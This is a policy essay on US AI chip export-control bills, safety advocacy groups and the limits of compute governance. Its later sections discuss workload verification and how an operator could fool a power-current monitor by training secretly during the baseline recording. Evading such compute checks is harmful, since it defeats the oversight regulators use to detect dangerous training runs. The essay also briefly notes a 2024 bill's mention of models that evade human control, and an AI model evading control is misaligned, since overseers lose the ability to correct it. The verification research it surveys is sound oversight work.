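Events of this kind can help a bill even when they don't match it closely. Talking Points Memo linked the push for export controls to an incident in August 2026, when Ukrainians found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile. Russia had also tested drones that used the module to choose targets without a human pilot's approval, and one of the drones killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. Nvidia said the modules were available from resellers. The Jetson Orin is a small computer for robots and drones, and it almost certainly falls outside the Chip Security Act,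 which covers the much more powerful chips used to train large models. A senator could still cite the missile in support of the bill, as proof that American chips end up in the wrong hands.

Given the dates, events can explain only part of the bills' progress. The House first passed a Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, before either the congressional report on DeepSeek or the Super Micro indictment. Leaders chose the three bills for the defence package four months before the Huang affair. During 2025, when reports of smuggling were already common, the Chip Security Act had no committee vote and the GAIN AI Act failed.

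Events seem to have affected the timing of legislation more than its direction. The Chip Security Act went ten months without a vote, then got one a week after the Super Micro indictment. By then its sponsors had also doubled some deadlines and allowed audits in place of location checks, so these concessions to industry may have mattered as much as the arrests.

This fits an idea that the political scientist John Kingdon developed in the 1980s. He argued that an event opens a brief opportunity for people who already have a proposal ready and enough political support to move it. Advocates of domestic oversight also had proposals ready, but in Senator Mark Warner's view, they lacked an event alarming enough to make Congress act.

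### What the safety groups supported

People who worry about AI catastrophes may have backed export bills because those bills had a chance of passing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the clearest possible example. Its parent organisation is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, but the fund's endorsement of the Chip Security Act was about the smuggling of chips to adversaries, which it called one of the most urgent gaps in American national security. The fund also said that location checks needed no kill switches, backdoors or changes to hardware.

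The Center for AI Safety Action Fund takes the same approach in its longer case for the bill. It points out that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China 15%, argues that this lead will grow into a wider economic advantage, and quotes Cotton and Trump administration officials. A Republican staff member could give the document to a member of Congress without explaining why AI might escape human control.

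ARI used similar messengers. Its release on the GAIN AI Act named Carson among security experts who included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Chris McGuire. The release identified Carson as a former under secretary of the Army, the post most likely to impress readers who care about defence.

No public document shows either group deciding to give up on domestic oversight because export controls were easier to pass, though their choice of arguments looks deliberate. ARI plainly didn't give up. It praised the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and fought to preserve state AI laws during the same period in which it supported at least three export bills. The Center for AI Policy had also welcomed Romney's bill. Someone who looks only at the bills that advanced will think safety groups concentrated on chips, because their domestic efforts had less effect.

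The Alliance for Secure AI fits the theory less clearly. In late 2026, its head, Brendan Steinhauser, expected Trump and Congress to bargain over control of chips. His prediction shows he was following the bills, but it isn't evidence that he preferred them to domestic rules.

Some supporters of chip tracking openly cited safety. Rehman complained that some of the Chip Security Act's deadlines were "longer than my AI timelines", meaning she expected very powerful AI to arrive before the rules did. She also had a future AI treaty in mind.

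If such supporters are using China to win votes for safety measures, opponents could reasonably ask what the bills are really for. Published criticism of the GAIN AI Act mostly raised other suspicions. *GAIN or Lose act?*, from the free-market advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, called it "protectionism dressed up as national security". This accuses the sponsors of favouring American buyers, which the act openly did. CSIS's comparison of the act with the diffusion rule comes closer to an accusation about safety, because that rule gave some foreign companies access to advanced models in return for safety and security measures.

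The suspicion of a hidden safety agenda has some basis, because the Action Fund's public arguments leave out much of what its parent organisation worries about. But those worries were easy to find. The group's website advertised, above its endorsement, a proposal to prevent "catastrophic escalation", and Foster has said publicly that he wants licences for operating advanced GPUs.

The text of the Chip Security Act also gives little support to the idea that safety groups controlled it. The sponsors seem to have dropped the study of workload verification within two months, and anyone who wanted to use the bill as a disguised way to oversee AI developers would have fought hard to keep it. A few safety groups could not have produced a 42–0 vote without the help of members who simply wanted to keep chips from China.

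### One idea or two agendas

The export bills can look like a repackaged safety proposal, as if researchers asked for oversight of compute, Congress refused, and supporters then presented the same idea as a way to beat China.

Some ideas for overseeing AI development were later turned toward national competition and export controls. Romney and his colleagues moved from a framework on extreme risks to a bill about American dominance. Customer checks for cloud companies were first meant to detect any unusually large training run, but became limits on Chinese users. Researchers who wanted to govern AI development as well as exports contributed a good deal to the idea of location verification.

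The October 2022 chip controls came before the main licensing proposals of 2023, and BIS justified them by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance. The 2023 safety plans included export controls from the start, before licensing had failed. Blumenthal and Hawley put export controls in the same framework as licensing, and Dario Amodei asked senators for a secure chip supply before he asked for tests.

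Lawmakers also included AI safety concerns in export-control legislation and later removed them. The 2024 Remote Access Security Act mentioned models that evade human control, but the House dropped those words from the version it passed in 2026, which won 369 votes without them.

In a 1998 book, the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used "securitisation" to describe how a speaker presents something as a threat to a community's survival to justify unusual measures. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. Both safety researchers and China hawks described advanced AI as such a threat. Congress was much more willing to accept the danger when it came from a rival state with an army than from an American company's product.

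The theory explains the difference in reception better than it explains the bills' details. Committees spent years weakening deadlines, bargaining with companies and adding exceptions, which is ordinary politics rather than an emergency response. Biden's use of a Cold War defence law to require reports from AI developers is a better example of an unusual power justified by security.

Two groups with different agendas appear to have come together because both agendas depended on the same chips. Safety researchers supplied some of the technical tools and a few of the advocates, while lawmakers worried about China supplied most of the votes. The groups could agree on finding chips smuggled into China, but they had no similar agreement about what the government should do with computing clusters bought legally in the United States.

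## What chip export controls can and cannot do for AI safety

Sastry and colleagues hoped compute would let governments see who was training the largest models, direct chips towards some projects and away from others, and stop a dangerous training run. Export controls mainly serve the second purpose. They can reduce the number of advanced chips in China, and the newer bills would help BIS keep track of chips elsewhere abroad, but officials could not use them to find out what a chip is computing.

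### One training run in three places

If a company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 of its own chips, each as fast as an H100, how much the US government knows about the run depends on where the chips are.

If an American company trains a model on chips in Texas, the government would learn nothing about the training run from the export measures. Huizenga's amendment to the defence bill, which the U.S. House of Representatives posted in June 2026, includes a clause that rules out reading the Chip Security Act as an instruction to regulate chips inside the United States. Officials would hear of the run only if the company volunteered the information or a state law required the company to disclose it. Under Biden's order, the company would have had to tell them in advance.

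If a Malaysian company owns the chips and keeps them in Kuala Lumpur, BIS would know more. The exporter would have needed a licence, so BIS would have the buyer's name, the number of chips and their stated use. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department could also keep a record of where the chips are and who uses them. From that record, officials could work out the most the company could train, but not whether it was training anything. They could calculate that 10,000 H100s need at least 139 days for a run of this size, and nearly a year at 40% of their rated speed.

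Trade records alone are a poor way to track chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI considers the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large.

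How much the US government would know about the chips used by a company in China depends on where the company got them. For licensed H200s, BIS would know the buyer and the stated use, though it has had trouble inspecting licensed users there. If the chips were smuggled, a tracking system might show that 10,000 chips had gone missing from Malaysia, but not which Chinese company had them. Chips made by Huawei would not appear in any American record.

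| Measure | Run in Texas | Run in Malaysia | Run in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting order, revoked in 2025 | The planned run, its security and test results | Nothing | Nothing |
| BIS export licence | Nothing | The buyer, the number of chips and the stated use | The same for licensed chips only |
| Chip Security Act | Nothing | Whether chips have been diverted; perhaps their location and user | Perhaps that chips have gone missing elsewhere |
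| AI OVERWATCH Act | Nothing | Nothing | Notice to Congress of some licences |

The MATCH Act would affect how many chips China can make, but would give the government no information about any of the three runs.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without something like know-your-customer checks, the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power. Such checks work only on customers who deal with an American company or one that cooperates with BIS. A company with smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them, so a ban could mean fewer large training runs in China but make the remaining ones harder to detect.

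The Texas case is the more serious gap, because American companies train most of the leading models. Congress can pass safety laws as well as export controls, as supporters of the controls can reply, but a law about chips in Malaysia does nothing for safety in Texas unless someone later extends it.

### From a chip's location to its workload

Some supporters hope for such an extension. A ping check requires each chip to hold a secret key, and an inspector checking training runs would need the same key to confirm which chip had produced a record. A list of exported chips would be a start on the registry that Shavit's monitoring scheme requires. BIS staff who learned to spot dummy servers in Malaysia could use that skill anywhere. Researchers already draw on both subjects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, cites Shavit's paper and a firmware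 design for enforcing chip export controls.

A key only identifies the chip. Verifying its workload, the program running on it, is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one method, compute accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips do. Inspectors check the register and then work out whether enough chip-hours are left over to hide a forbidden run.

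A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors confirm what the chips were doing for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unverified, enough for about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed. Hiding a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in those unverified hours would take more than seven years. Inspectors can therefore accept small gaps in the account, as long as they know that the declared work is genuine.

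An inspector can check a declared computation by repeating a sample of it. But GPUs round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so repeating the same calculation can give a slightly different answer. If the inspector accepts small differences, a dishonest operator has some room to hide extra work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that an inspector can reproduce a finished language model's output exactly, including the rounding errors, if the operator supplies the right details of its setup. The inspector doesn't need identical chips, because software can imitate several Nvidia chips. The result covers inference, which means running a finished model, and checking a declared training run on thousands of chips is a bigger task.

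The operator might also run undeclared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, so that an outside party can test whether the declared work accounts for it. The method does not cover undeclared clusters. A record of exported chips could help find those outside the United States, which is the best technical reason to treat the Chip Security Act as groundwork.

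Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to detect forbidden training without relying on the chip. He measured a GPU's electric current with a Rogowski coil, a loop of wire that fits around a power cable, and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (inference or idling) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When an operator alternated hidden training with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

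The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. A real system would have to combine readings from many chips. Kimpson found a worse weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording "permitted" work, the monitor can learn to accept training and then miss it without any sign that something is wrong. Someone trustworthy would have to supervise the first recording.

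The test also assumed that all training was forbidden. A regulator in Texas would want to allow small training runs and find large ones, so it would need to count operations as well as recognise training.

### Chips that could prove what they did, or refuse

A more ambitious plan would build the checks into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions for the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could sign and encrypt reports about them. For example, a developer might prove that a run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without showing anyone its code or data. The owner or a regulator could also load rules that limit what the AI chip may do.

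This goes far beyond a location check, and some of the necessary parts don't exist. Nvidia's confidential computing features can protect and verify work on a chip, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that current versions did not support jobs spread over several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation of chips would have broader support.

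*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares approaches ranging from new software to custom hardware and finds a trade-off between security and speed of deployment. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. The same paper suggests a cruder measure that limits the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to each other but very slow links to anything outside the group. The slow links could carry text generated for users, but not the enormous tables of numbers that chips exchange during a large training run.

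### Could the Chip Security Act's study lead there?

Under the June 2026 amendment, the Commerce Department could study workload verification for exported chips. The original bill named workload verification explicitly. The amendment doesn't, but it lets the department examine "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" to prevent the unauthorised use, access or exploitation of chips. A Secretary could reasonably treat a training run that breaks the terms of an export licence as unauthorised use. If Congress enacted the amendment in December 2026, the first study would be due by December 2028, with updates every year until 2031. The retrofit might be ready to test by then.

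A Secretary who did not already want to go that far would have little reason to. The study's stated purposes are to improve export compliance, catch smugglers and protect American leadership in technology. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require anything that hinders a chip's functions, as a guarantee processor that halted a training run plainly would. A processor that only reported the run's size might not hinder them, but the Secretary could still choose not to require it.

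None of this would apply to the company in Texas unless Congress passed another law, which the industry would presumably oppose more strongly than it opposed the location checks. The study could still make such a law easier to write by giving legislators official estimates of the mechanisms' costs and weaknesses.

### Do controls speed up a race?

Export controls might make AI development more dangerous by convincing each side that the other is racing. Chinese leaders could respond to a ban by spending more on AI and giving less attention to safety, and American companies could cite China when they object to delays at home. In July 2026 Chow described the plan to put three chip measures in the defence bill as a new escalation in the rivalry. If the Chinese government sees chip rules as an attempt to hold it back, it may also be less willing to let inspectors into its data centres.

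The usual reply is that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he combines a slower pace at home with continued export controls. The latest comparison of open and closed models suggests a lead of about three months, and his proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next would use up most or all of it. If chip controls are meant to give companies time for safety, they need to produce a longer lead. Even then, the lead helps only if someone makes the leading companies use it for safety, which the export bills don't do.

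Controls could also be used in negotiations. Shavit thought the two governments might relax them in return for verified limits on how the chips were used. That would require workload checks, which neither country has yet, and a US administration willing to give up a restriction that both parties in Congress want to put into law.

### Chinese chips and foreign distrust

If China can't buy American chips, it has more reason to make its own. That is a problem for safety because Chinese chips contain no American keys or firmware, so the more of them China uses, the less an American tracking system would cover.

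A chip ban can't keep China's training runs below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because Huawei makes its own chips. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites CNAS's average of several estimates, which is that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026. At full speed, that many chips could do 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in under four days. They won't all be in one cluster, but a small share of them would be enough for a run above the threshold. A treaty that limited training would therefore have to cover Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's.

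Supporters of the controls reply that Chinese production is still limited. According to the same post, Huawei's best available chip has about 60% of the H100's performance, and the company doesn't plan to release one close to the H200 until the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the lag to American controls on chipmaking equipment, which make mass production more expensive, and to unstable, poorly documented software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

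This reply is convincing about the short term. It also suggests that controls on equipment, such as those in the MATCH Act, do more to slow Chinese chipmaking than selling China finished chips would. But chip controls may have increased support for Beijing's push for domestic suppliers among Chinese companies that would otherwise have ignored it, and nobody can say how much sooner Huawei will catch up as a result.

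Foreign buyers may also distrust American chips if the chips report to Washington. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in June 2026 that they expected better checks to bring faster export approvals, higher sales and access to new markets, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The companies acknowledged that they would profit from the bill.

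Some people hope to extend location checks to workloads, which makes this distrust more reasonable, since a later firmware update might also report what a buyer is training. A Commerce Secretary's promises won't remove the distrust, because the next Secretary can change the rules.

Technical choices might help more. The guarantee processor would ideally have an open-source design, so that buyers could check it for hidden functions. They would still need a way to confirm that the factory had followed it. Kimpson's coil and the data recorder avoid some of the problem because they sit outside the chip, where both sides can examine them. These methods suit a treaty between rivals better than a tracking system run by one country does.

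### How much compute have the controls kept from China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first started with public allegations of diversion, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false claims and undetected smuggling. The second estimated the number of sellers in China's grey market and how many chips each one handled. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is encouraging, but both depend on guesses. The first assumes, for example, that the public has heard about roughly a quarter of all smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases also account for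 almost 90% of the alleged chips, and neither has been proved in court.

Perfect enforcement would have cut China's compute by a third under the middle estimate, by about a fifth at the low end of the range, and by more than half at the high end. A developer whose training runs all shrank by a third would need methods 1.5 times as efficient to make up the difference. With algorithms improving three- to sixfold a year, that would take about three to four months. This modest delay is a rough guide to the most that the Chip Security Act could have achieved on its own if it had been in force and had worked perfectly.

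It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which BIS mostly permitted until November 2026, and the larger number they might have bought without the October 2022 controls.

### What the gap between models measures

Another approach is to measure how far behind Chinese models are. The usual method compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and most of the best closed ones are American. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

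The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two recent Chinese models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The choice of test strongly affects how far behind open models appear to be. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but only 4 to 6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. It also found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, found the widest gap on record, almost 10 months, in December 2024, with DeepSeek's V3. It put the gap at about two to three and a half months by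 mid-2026. Someone could cite these findings to argue either that the controls were working or that they weren't.

None of these figures isolates the effect of export controls. Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, even though Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford. Some of the gap must therefore come from which companies choose to publish their weights. The comparison also excludes unreleased models, so the actual gap between the leading American and Chinese companies could be larger or smaller.

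Chip numbers alone would predict a much wider gap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses figures that put China's AI supercomputing capacity at a fifth of America's. At the same three- to sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress, a developer with a fifth of the compute would need roughly 11 to 18 months to catch up. Chinese developers evidently make up for part of the shortage. They can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, concentrate their chips on a few training runs, and work harder on efficiency because they have to. American companies also divide their larger supply among many competing developers and use much of it to serve customers.

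Comparing the best Chinese and American models is a poor way to measure the effect of a chip shortage. A Chinese company might match an American model three months later and still lack the chips to offer it to as many people, or to run as many copies of it for AI research or cyberattacks. Export controls could therefore greatly limit how much Chinese companies can use their models while barely changing the models' test scores. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know how many chips Chinese companies use for training and how many for running finished models, which they could not learn from export licences or location checks.
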